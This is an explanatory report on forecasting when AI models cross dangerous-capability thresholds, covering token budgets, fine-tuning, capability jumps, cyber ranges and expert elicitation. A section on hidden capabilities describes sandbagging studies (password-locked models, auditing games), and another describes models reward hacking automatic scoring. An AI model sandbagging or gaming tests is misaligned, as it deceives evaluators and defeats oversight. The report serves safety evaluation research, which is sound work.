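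Even at the limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid only about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive, so five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550. AISI nevertheless keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its long-running trend, because without it the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The lower limit makes sense for comparing models with each other, but anyone who compares the resulting horizon with a danger threshold needs to add back the doublings that the limit leaves out.

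A fixed token limit also distorts the estimated growth rate. AISI found that longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these tasks separate the newest models from older ones. For models from the past year, the trend in hacking horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the lower limit. If the same correction applies to that estimate, the true doubling time is about 2.9 months. An evaluator who used the tight limit would then underestimate both current capability and its growth by the next test.

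It's less clear how far these results extend beyond hacking. AISI points out that METR's results suggest performance on some software tasks stops improving at high budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four AI agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens peaked and then shrank. Beyond some point, several fresh attempts were a better use of tokens than one longer attempt. Evaluators who extend a straight line far past the largest budget they tested will therefore probably overestimate how much capability they missed.

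### Refusals, fine-tuning and broken tasks

Evaluations normally count a refusal as a failure, even when the model knows the answer. If a model could correctly answer 60% of a set of virology questions but refuses one in five of them at random, it will score 48%. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), developers try to separate refusals from real inability when they compare models. Open refusals are easy to count, but vague or deliberately unhelpful answers are harder to spot and may remain after a model is trained to stop refusing.

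Fine-tuning can improve performance more than better prompting does, at least for small models. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on synthetic records of hacking sessions. On a benchmark of hacking exercises, the fine-tuned model solved 7.7% of tasks on the first attempt, compared with 2.0% for the original. Giving the original a second attempt raised its score only to 3.0%.

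It is debatable whether training of this kind brings out a skill or teaches a new one. The crossing probability depends instead on whether the people in the threat scenario could do the same training. Anyone can fine-tune a model as they like if they steal its weights or the developer publishes them. A customer who can only send prompts cannot fine-tune the model, so an evaluator who includes fine-tuning in that customer's case will overstate the risk.

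Faulty tasks produce a smaller but better-measured error. The seven faulty tasks that METR removed had lowered the measured time horizons of GPT-5 and its successor by about 0.36 doublings. Evaluators can find many such faults by reading the transcripts of failed runs, so this is one of the easier errors to correct.

### Models that hide what they can do

A model sandbags when it performs below its real ability on a test. It might do so because it recognises the test and has some reason to score badly. Poor training could also accidentally cause sandbagging, or a dishonest developer could train the model to do it to fool outside evaluators.

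Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, note that current models already have many of the abilities sandbagging would require. They can recognize when they are being tested, behave differently in response, and imitate a weaker system's performance. This does not show that models actually sandbag on dangerous-capability tests.

To estimate the size of the gap, an evaluator needs to know how often the model recognises a test and how much lower it scores when it does, on tasks of equal difficulty. If it recognises 60% of tasks as tests and scores 10 percentage points lower on those, its overall score is 6 points too low. A model that recognises every test but tries its best on all of them has no gap from this cause. The drop in score is much harder to measure than the recognition rate, because a task that looks less like a test usually differs in other ways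 too.

Researchers have built models with hidden abilities and tried to recover those abilities. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) used models that performed well only if the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to restore full performance without the password. Because they knew what each model could do with the password, they could measure how much of the hidden ability each method recovered.

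On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on examples from one subject often recovered performance in others too, as long as the model's ability in the first subject was also hidden.

Poor demonstrations worked less well. When the examples came from a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked models outperformed that model but often remained well short of their real ability, regardless of the number of examples. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which evaluators fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier Claude. Anthropic intended its 30% estimates for Claude 3 Opus to allow for shortfalls in elicitation, and this result suggests a shortfall that evaluators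 could easily have missed.

If no good examples exist but evaluators can recognise a correct answer, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct attempts. This method recovered most of the hidden ability in coding when the model sometimes succeeded by chance. It did much worse in mathematics when the model was imitating a very weak system, because the model almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

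Taylor and colleagues studied a harder case, in which one team prepared five models, some of them made to underperform deliberately, and a second team tried to identify which. After 160 hours of work without fine-tuning, the second team had classified one model correctly. It missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. With 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune, it classified two of the five correctly.

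The second team was much better at recovering the hidden ability than at identifying which models were sandbagging. One correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so the team could not treat an improvement as proof of sandbagging. A forecaster can tolerate this ambiguity, because if one demonstration makes a model much more dangerous, people who can fine-tune the model can obtain that dangerous capability whether or not it was sandbagging. However, demonstrations of tasks on which a model was not sandbagging did not help, and neither did training against refusals.

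These results are encouraging for skills that human experts can demonstrate. An evaluator who suspects a model of hiding ordinary laboratory knowledge can ask a virologist for a few good answers. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can write a correct example of a task that only the model can do. Good examples would also be scarce for CB-2, because few people have the expertise. Both experiments also used models that other researchers had given a hidden ability, and an ability that a model hides without being set up to do so may be harder to recover.

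### When tests overstate the danger

Some of the improvement from larger budgets would not help a real attacker. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, a task with a right answer counted as solved if any of the model's submissions was correct. Someone using the model would still have to work out which answer to trust. In attempts without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks when the researchers counted only the first or last submission. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

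Feedback during the attempt made an even clearer difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and by 9.3 points when it was not. A hacker often gets this feedback automatically, because a break-in either works or fails. Someone trying to grow a virus may wait days for a result and then not know which step went wrong. AISI suspects that extra computing helps less where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable. The figure of 2.8 doublings from hacking tests is therefore probably too high for biology.

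A model can also score points without having the skill being tested. It may have seen the answers in training, so developers try to remove test material from their training data. It may also find a way to satisfy the automatic scoring without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for reward hacks with software and by hand, and several people review the suspicious runs before it finalizes the scores, which is slow. A missed reward hack raises the measured horizon, just as a broken task can lower it.

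Training on similar tasks is harder to correct for, because the model actually learns to do them. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that METR's tasks in the range that mattered most for recent models were mainly hacking exercises and machine-learning work, which developers have their own reasons to train on. That range had only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. That horizon would be accurate for those tasks but too high for less similar work.

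Even when a model completes a task without cheating, its success may be weak evidence of how well it would do real work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that software can check. Agents performed substantially worse when people judged the whole of their work instead of relying on automatic scoring. METR's human completion times may also be too long, because the contractors who set them knew less about each task than someone who does that job every day. A "two-hour" task is closer to two hours for a new employee than for an experienced one, so a model with a two-hour horizon replaces less than two hours of an expert's time.

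In biology too, Mythos 5.1's test scores were more impressive than the help expert testers got from it. The Frontier Model Forum describes a more direct method, in which novices attempt a simulated attack with and without the model. The difference in their success rates measures what the model adds. Such a trial can still understate the danger if the novices use the model badly, so it doesn't remove the elicitation gap.

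### From causes to a distribution

To calculate a crossing probability, an evaluator has to turn this evidence into a probability distribution over possible gaps. The numbers differ by subject and by how thorough the test was. This example uses the invented model from earlier, with a horizon of 16 hours, a threshold of 40 hours and a measurement error of 0.5 doublings.

In the mildest case, the evaluators did a good job and left only small faults in the tools and tasks. The gap is 0.3 doublings, close to the effect of METR's seven faulty tasks. In the middle case, an attacker uses four times as many tokens as the evaluators did. AISI's hacking horizons rose by 2.8 doublings when the budget grew twentyfold, or about 0.65 for each doubling of the budget, so the gap is 1.3 doublings. In the worst case, the evaluators missed something large, such as a hidden skill or a new set of tools, and the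 gap is 3 doublings. The percentages in the second column are judgements.

| Case | Probability | Gap, in doublings | Chance that today's model is above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small faults only | 60% | 0.3 | 2% |
| Attacker uses four times the tokens | 30% | 1.3 | 48% |
| Something large missed | 10% | 3.0 | Nearly 100% |
| All cases together | 100% | 0.87 on average | 26% |

The result is far above the 10% from the earlier calculation, which had a smaller average gap and no long tail. It also depends on the shape of the distribution. A bell curve with the same average and spread as the three cases would give 32% instead of 26%, and if the threshold were 160 hours, it would give 0.6% instead of 2.6%. Almost all of that 2.6% comes from the worst case. When the threshold is distant, evaluators should therefore spend most of their effort on the chance that they missed something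 large, because a few more hours of work on the prompts will hardly change the estimate.

If the threshold refers to real harm, the evaluator should also lower the capability estimate to correct for clean tasks and easy feedback, which overstate what the model can do in practice. If this overstatement averages one doubling, with a standard deviation of 0.7, the probability that today's model is above the threshold falls from 26% to 12%. The two corrections nearly cancel on average, but not in the worst case, which accounts for about two-thirds of the remaining probability. An evaluator who left out both because they seemed to balance would estimate a probability of only 0.4%.

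The causes overlap, so adding up separate estimates for each would usually overstate the gap. Better tools may help partly because they let a model use more tokens, and fine-tuning may remove refusals as well as add skill. The safest approach is to try the combination an attacker would use, at several budgets, and measure how far the score rises. Evaluators then only have to guess about the methods they didn't try.

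### Why the gap grows after release

After a developer finishes testing a model, the recorded score stays the same while people keep finding ways to get more out of it. Davidson and colleagues stress that many people can take part, because most of these techniques cost very little compared with training a model. Thousands of users may spend a year trying new tools and prompts, while a developer's evaluators have only a few weeks, and any user can publish a method that works.

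Falling token prices have a similar effect. If the price of a token halves in a year, an attacker can buy twice as many for the same money. At AISI's rate for hacking tasks, that alone would add about 0.65 doublings to the model's horizon. In the invented example, the probability that this unchanged model is above the threshold would rise from 26% to 51%, or from 12% to 23% after the correction for clean tasks. Gains from extra tokens may slow before then, as they did in *When Agents Slow Down*, so these figures are closer to upper estimates than to forecasts.

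For a successor model, evaluators have to avoid counting the same improvement twice. A trend line through several years of test results already includes some progress in tools, because METR and others tested each model with the methods available at the time. Only improvements faster than the pace in that trend count toward the successor's gap. A model that stays on the market without further training has no growth term, so any increase in its capability comes entirely from the widening gap.

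The starting gap may also be larger for each new model. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually score higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. In AISI's hacking tests, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, while older models gained less. An evaluator who measures the gap on last year's model and applies it to this year's will therefore tend to underestimate it. Retesting a few released models every few months, with the newest tools and a larger budget, would show how quickly their gaps are growing.

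## How well can jumps in capability be forecast?

The 10% chance of a sudden jump in the invented example was a guess, but any estimate that the crossing probability is very low depends almost entirely on that figure.

To replace the guess with an estimate, a forecaster has to distinguish three kinds of change. General measures, such as time horizons and capabilities indexes, usually rise along a smooth trend that a forecaster can extend. A model may go from failing a particular dangerous task every time to succeeding almost every time, even though the general measures are rising no faster than usual. Occasionally the trend itself gets steeper, which makes every forecast based on the old trend too low.

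### How a smooth trend can end in a sudden pass

Suppose that breaking into a company's network takes 50 steps and that one mistake ruins the attempt. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes all 50 with a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. At 95% per step the chance is 7.7%, and at 99% it is 61%.

| Reliability per step | Average steps before the first mistake | Chance of completing all 50 | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts |
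|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 95% | 18 | 7.7% | 55% |
| 97.5% | 28 | 28% | 96% |
| 99% | 39 | 61% | Over 99.9% |

If the error rate halves every four months, it falls smoothly from 10% to 1.25% in a year. The chance of completing the whole attack rises from 0.5% at the start to 17% after six months and 53% after twelve. An evaluator who made one attempt at each of these three points could easily record two failures and then a pass, and conclude that the model's capability had jumped.

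The average number of steps completed rises much more evenly than the rate of full success, so it is better to extrapolate. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule, and that giving credit for partly correct answers made them smooth. They were probably right about many benchmarks, but an attacker needs the whole attack to work, so partial credit improves the forecast but doesn't make the rise in full successes any less sudden.

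The arithmetic assumes that every step is equally hard and that mistakes are independent. Real agents often notice a mistake and try again, which raises their chance of success. But one step may also need a skill the model lacks. If a model is 99% reliable on 49 steps and 1% reliable on the last, it completes the attack 0.6% of the time. Raising its reliability on that one step to 90% raises the completion rate to 55%, although average reliability across the steps only rises from 97.0% to 98.8%. General measures would have given little warning of that jump, so evaluators need to know where failed attempts stop as well as how many fail.

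### From compute and loss to capability

Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Researchers have known since 2020 that loss falls predictably as models and their training data grow. A widely used formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), D is the amount of training text, and E is a floor that no model can get below. Researchers estimate the other constants from smaller training runs. If both exponents are 0.3, doubling N and D removes 19% of the loss above the floor, and the next doubling removes 19% of a smaller remainder.

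Forecasts of a model's loss can be very accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It is harder to predict the finished model's capabilities from its loss.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan also points out that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives the figures. OpenAI measured its losses on its own code, so they are not comparable with Anthropic's.

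| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Even with perfect knowledge of the losses, a forecaster who ranked these models by loss would have put them in the wrong order.

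Loss predicts scores much better when a company's later training stays roughly the same. Kaplan's figures include seven Anthropic models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased. A straight line through six of the seven predicts a score of 184.8 for the strongest unreleased model, which had a loss of 0.225 and actually scored 186.3. Seven models from one company are a small sample, but an error of 1.5 points would be small enough for estimating most crossing probabilities. The same line predicts 157 for a model with a loss of 0.279, but the three Sonnet models with that loss, from two years ago, scored 130 to 140.5, about 16 to 27 points lower. There's no reason to expect the line to stay accurate after the next big change in training.

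Total training compute predicts capability less well than loss does. Kaplan argues that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, and most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If an evaluator had estimated how much compute a dangerous model would need, as METR's policy template suggests, a model could have crossed the threshold with much less.

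Pretraining loss also fell unexpectedly fast in 2026. OpenAI published its history of losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). From those figures, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times, and reports that Epoch AI's capabilities index did not speed up nearly as much. A forecaster who had seen the losses early and assumed the earlier relationship between loss and capability would have predicted a much larger jump in capability than occurred.

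### Predicting one benchmark from others

Another approach forecasts from models' existing benchmark scores rather than from details of their training. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) uses scores from about 100 public models. Scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, so a few underlying numbers can summarise a model's ability. Model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into that ability. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve that the method predicted from small models alone. It also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler, non-agentic benchmarks.

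Once evaluators have run a new model on ordinary benchmarks, they can use its scores to estimate its result on a slow or expensive dangerous-capability test and decide whether to run that test early. This only works for a model that has already been trained. To estimate the probability that a model will cross a threshold, evaluators also need a forecast for models that do not exist yet.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried to supply one. They compared six methods. Two of them went straight from compute or release date to a benchmark score. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score. One of the general measures was the main common factor in benchmark results, which explains about 80% of the variation between models. The other was the Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site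 where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The conversion has two steps:

z = cx + d

y = 1 / (1 + e^−(ez + f))

In the first line, x is the release date (or the logarithm of training compute), z is general ability, and c and d are constants fitted to the strongest models. The second line converts ability into a score y between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. In that line, e^ is the exponential function, but the e that multiplies z is a fitted constant, as is f.

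The methods were tested by fitting each one to the scores of earlier models and predicting the scores of later ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for the strongest models, in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
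| Through the common factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute in both two-step methods, presumably because it also reflects better algorithms. A forecast's typical error can be used to estimate the chance of an alert. For example, if the date-and-Elo method forecasts a score of 70% at the next test and the alert score is 80%, a typical error of 9.5 points gives about a 15% chance of an alert, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. But some of the test periods lasted only two months, so there is little evidence on how quickly the error grows over longer periods.

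They then forecast that by January 2026 agents would score 54% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, with simple tools and 87% with the best available ones. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The 87% forecast was therefore a little high, and the 54% forecast was far below what a strong model could do, which fits their warning that the method did not account for reasoning models.

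Their third benchmark, RE-Bench, tests machine learning research engineering and is the closest to a real safety threshold. They expected agents to match human experts on it around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval of almost eight years fairly reflects the uncertainty, but it would be of little help to a company deciding whether to test in three months or six.

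Pimpale and colleagues also cite Owen (2024), who found that compute predicted average scores across a large set of tasks but not scores on individual tasks. This seriously limits forecasts of dangerous capabilities, which are usually much more like a single task than an average of many.

### Estimating successes too rare to see

A model may fail a task in all of 1,000 trials and still succeed when users try it a million times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate how likely such events are from small samples. They measured the probability that each request would produce a harmful answer, rather than just recording whether it did. Many requests that a model appears to refuse have a small chance of working, and the most effective requests account for much of the danger.

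Researchers found that the probability that the most effective requests succeed grows in a regular way as the number of requests increases. If p is the probability that only 1 in n requests exceeds, then −log(−log p) increases linearly with log n. Every tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −log p by the same factor.

Suppose the best request in 100 works with a probability of 0.1% and the best in 1,000 with a probability of 1%. On a logarithmic scale, 1% is two-thirds as far from certainty as 0.1%. If each further tenfold increase in requests shrinks the distance by the same factor, the best request in 10,000 would work 4.6% of the time and the best in 100,000 would work 13% of the time. An evaluator who had run only 1,000 requests, none of which worked more than 1% of the time, could therefore warn that users sending 100,000 would probably find one that works about one time in eight.

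In tests with requests for chemical and biological instructions, the forecasts for the most dangerous request were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. For safety, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution.

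Jones and colleagues tested the method on at most a thousand times as many requests as the evaluation had used, and the later requests came from the same source as the earlier ones. Requests no longer come from the same source when an attacker studies the model and changes tactics. The experiments tested fixed models for harmful answers or misaligned actions. The method can improve the estimate of what today's model might do when more people use it, but it does not forecast what a successor might do. Evaluators could try the same idea on multi-step attacks by estimating a success rate of one in 5,000 before anyone has seen a success, although these experiments did not test that.

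### When the trend itself changes

Forecasts from a trend line usually assume that the line stays straight, but capability trends steepened in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by about 40% in October 2024. Both changes came around the time developers turned to reasoning models and spent more on reinforcement learning.

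Epoch's data ran to December 2025, about 20 months after the break. Some delay is unavoidable, because a change in slope looks like noise at first. If an index has been rising by 13.6 points a year and the rate suddenly doubles, the gap above the old trend line grows by about 1.1 points a month. Judging by Anthropic's interval for Mythos 5.1, a single score has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. The gap therefore takes about five months to reach two standard deviations, which is nearly the whole interval between tests on a six-month schedule.

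The faster trend may also not apply to every danger. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. One other test showed no acceleration, though it had too little early data to be conclusive. Nobody has shown that the software trend holds for laboratory biology.

The length of software tasks that AI models can complete is still growing fast. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that it doubles every 3.6 months, with the best public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, it would double five times in eighteen months, growing by a factor of 32, compared with about 7 at METR's older doubling time of 6.5 months. The doubling time has held up well when analysts vary the method, but ErnestScribbler points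 out a possible bias that only METR's unpublished data could test. If METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks than on the easier ones, the estimated trend would be wrong.

In January 2026, Cotra used this trend to predict that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. The older trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra adjusted it upwards for signs of faster growth. Seven weeks later, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, more than double the leading figure in January, and Cotra called the prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By November, the best public figure was 27 hours, close to the original median. METR had changed its tasks in between, so this doesn't fully vindicate the forecast, but the March reaction was at least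 as much of a misjudgement as the January forecast.

#### Mythos Preview

A result on Anthropic's own index caused similar alarm in April 2026. The company had fitted a line to the scores of eight models, ending with Opus 4.6, and found growth of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above the line, reaching that level about five months earlier than the line predicted.

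If measurement noise were the only source of error, a model would land that far above the trend about 2% of the time. Doubling the standard deviation to allow for uncertainty about the trend line and for uneven progress raises the chance to about 15%. Nobody had published such a probability beforehand, so it's hard to say how surprised a good forecaster should have been.

Anthropic's estimates of the new growth rate depended heavily on where it placed the break in the trend. Estimated growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a factor of 1.9) with a break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (a factor of 4.3) with a break at Opus 4.6. The second estimate relies almost entirely on one unusual model.

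Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days later and was only 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the error bars. At the time, this was good evidence that Mythos Preview was a one-off. It was weaker evidence against a lasting change, because Anthropic must have done most of the work on Opus 4.7 before Mythos Preview could have helped. Later models and METR's October assessment of acceleration inside Anthropic both supported a lasting change.

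Forecasts also depend on whether the forecaster has scores for unreleased models. In Kaplan's figures, Fable 5.2, the strongest released Claude model, scores 179.4, while an unreleased model from November scores 186.3. An outsider who extends the trend from public scores starts 6.9 points too low, or about half a year of growth at the old rate of 13.6 points a year.

### Scales without equal units

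All these forecasts treat each point on a capability score as an equal gain. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing capability scale has equal steps. A one-degree rise on a thermometer is the same amount of heating wherever it starts, but on a benchmark, the step from 10% to 20% may be trivial and the step from 90% to 95% enormous, or the reverse.

A capabilities index has the same problem. Epoch assumes that a model's benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve as the model's ability rises relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Under that curve, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 27% to 88% counts as three. Other curves would fit the data about as well but give different distances. Benchmark designers also choose questions that separate the current models, so steady gains can partly reflect how they write new tests.

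Time horizons have the same difficulty. The step from Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) added more hours than all earlier progress combined, but it was only a little over one doubling, and there had been many doublings before it. Lewis concludes that the nearly straight line of the capabilities index and the steep curve of the time horizon are essentially the same picture with the vertical axis stretched.

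A forecast of "five more points" on Anthropic's index would have meant something different in September than in December. In September, the company put Mythos 5.1 at about 162, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130. Kaplan's December figures put Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, at 174.6, with Sonnet still at 130. The gap with Sonnet grew by 39% although neither model had changed. A new edition of the index or a different way of running the tests could explain this.

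The objection affects crossing probabilities less than it might seem to, because stretching a scale does not change the order of the models. If a model has a 20% chance of scoring above the threshold on one scale, it has the same chance on any stretched version, as long as the threshold is stretched in the same way. An evaluator who already has a good set of possible outcomes can therefore use any of these scales to estimate the chance of a crossing.

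Extrapolation is more vulnerable to Lewis's objection, because a trend that is straight on one scale curves on another, and the two diverge more the further ahead they are extended. The difference is usually small compared with the other errors over four months, but it could account for most of the forecast over three years. Thresholds that refer to the rate of progress are affected most. "Twice as fast" has a definite meaning only if the scale's units are equal, and Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on that comparison. The objection is therefore a good reason to define a threshold by something a model can do, even when the forecast comes from an index.

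### The hardest cyber range

"The Last Ones", one of AISI's earlier simulated networks, or cyber ranges, has 32 steps. *How good is Mythos?*, a 2026 commentary, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all of them, doing so in at least one of ten attempts. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need 93% reliability per step to finish the range 10% of the time, and 99.7% to finish it 90% of the time.

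The change on AISI's hardest range was more abrupt. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both models had compromised the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded. AISI had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

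A model can go from always failing a task to always succeeding much faster than METR's time-horizon curve would predict, because the curve averages over many different tasks and a single task can change much faster than the average. On that curve, with β at 1, a model needs 8.5 doublings of its time horizon to go from a 5% to a 95% success rate on a task of fixed length, which would take about two and a half years at the current pace.

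A small number of runs can also make a change look larger than it is. Suppose each model had ten runs. No successes in ten is compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, and ten successes with a rate as low as 74%. If the attack had 50 independent steps, a 26% success rate would require 97.3% reliability per step, and a 74% rate would require 99.4%. The error rate per step would have fallen from 2.7% to 0.6%, a little over two halvings. Each halving roughly doubles the length of task a model can finish, and AISI's hacking horizons double about every 2.9 months after correction for tight token limits. On these assumptions, about six months of ordinary progress could produce the whole jump from no successes to ten.

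That is the least surprising interpretation, but parts of AISI's account are evidence against it. Both models did original security research during the attack, so they may have acquired a skill that the earlier model lacked, as in the example with one very hard step. The conditions also favored the models, because AISI had switched the safeguards off, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol did not have the same access, some of the improvement came from that extra access.

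### Which jumps could have had a useful probability

The cyber range is the easiest of these cases to forecast. Time horizons on hacking tasks had been doubling every few months, and a model had already beaten an easier range in April. A forecaster could reasonably have given a probability of perhaps 80% that some model would beat the hardest range within a year. Whether the next OpenAI model would do it was harder to forecast. A sensible probability would have been 30% or 40% if GPT-5.6 Sol often got most of the way through, but nearer 10% if it always stopped at the same early obstacle. Either probability would have justified preparing defences in advance.

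Before Mythos Preview, an outsider could have roughly estimated the probability of a jump in capability, but not when it would happen. Anthropic had eight models close to its trend line and no clear jump. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, adds one to the number of events and two to the number of trials, then divides the first by the second. That gives 1/10, or 10%, for the next model. After Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, with one jump in ten models, the estimate rises to 2/12, or about 17%. The method is crude, but anyone using it would not have treated a jump as practically impossible. Anthropic could have made a better forecast once pretraining had finished and it knew the model's loss, provided the later training was similar to that of earlier models.

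The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 was much harder to forecast. There were no earlier cases to count, nothing in the loss indicated it, and the benchmark results available at the time came from models trained differently. OpenAI's researchers could watch scores rise during reinforcement learning, but people outside the company could do little more than make a general allowance for surprises. The faster fall in loss in 2026 was also hard to forecast, because the best-known theory implied the opposite.

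Evaluators should forecast the trend, base the margin of error on how far off past forecasts were, and then add a separate probability of a jump, starting at around 10% to 20% for each new model. That probability should rise when a developer changes its training method or builds a much larger model. The developer knows about either change months before its evaluators have anything to test.

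## How should expert judgements be gathered and combined?

Some inputs to the calculation have to come from judgement, including the chance that the next model will jump ahead of the trend. In the earlier example, the most important of these was the threshold's place on the time-horizon scale. If one employee guesses the threshold, the published probability will depend mostly on that guess, even if the developer calculates everything else carefully.

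Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for questioning several experts and combining their probability judgements. Without such a procedure, people tend to meet, hear the most senior person's number first and settle near it. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, argue that early AI risk models must rely heavily on elicitation because many of the harms have no precedent. They hope better tests will gradually reduce the need for it.

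### Delphi, IDEA, SHELF and Cooke's model

Delphi is the oldest of the common procedures, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces it to a 1963 paper by Dalkey and Helmer. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons without names, and the experts answer again. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. Because the answers are anonymous, a junior researcher can disagree with a famous one without consequences. But experts may move towards the middle just because they have seen the others' answers, and two people who have read a question differently may exchange written comments for weeks without noticing.

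The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) includes a discussion, which helps to catch misreadings of the question. Experts first study the question and answer it privately. They then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who tries to clear up ambiguous wording and draw out evidence but does not push for agreement. Finally, the experts give second private estimates, which the facilitator combines mathematically.

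For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adopts these four questions to reduce overconfidence. Since experts choose their own confidence levels, the facilitator has to convert their ranges to a common level. Suppose an expert's best guess is that an attacker would need a model with a 30-hour time horizon, and the expert is 60% confident that the true value is between 20 and 50 hours. To get an 80% range, the usual method multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives about 17 to 57 hours.

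The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) aims for agreement among experts. After training and a review of the evidence, each expert privately states a plausible range, a median and quartiles, and the facilitator turns these into a probability curve. The experts see all the curves and discuss why they differ. The facilitator then asks the group what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to the whole discussion, and the group settles on one curve. SHELF suits a quantity such as where the threshold lies on the time-horizon scale, for which a developer needs a single curve. It takes a lot of time for each quantity. A persuasive expert can also shift the group's curve a long way, so a developer should publish the private curves as well as the final one.

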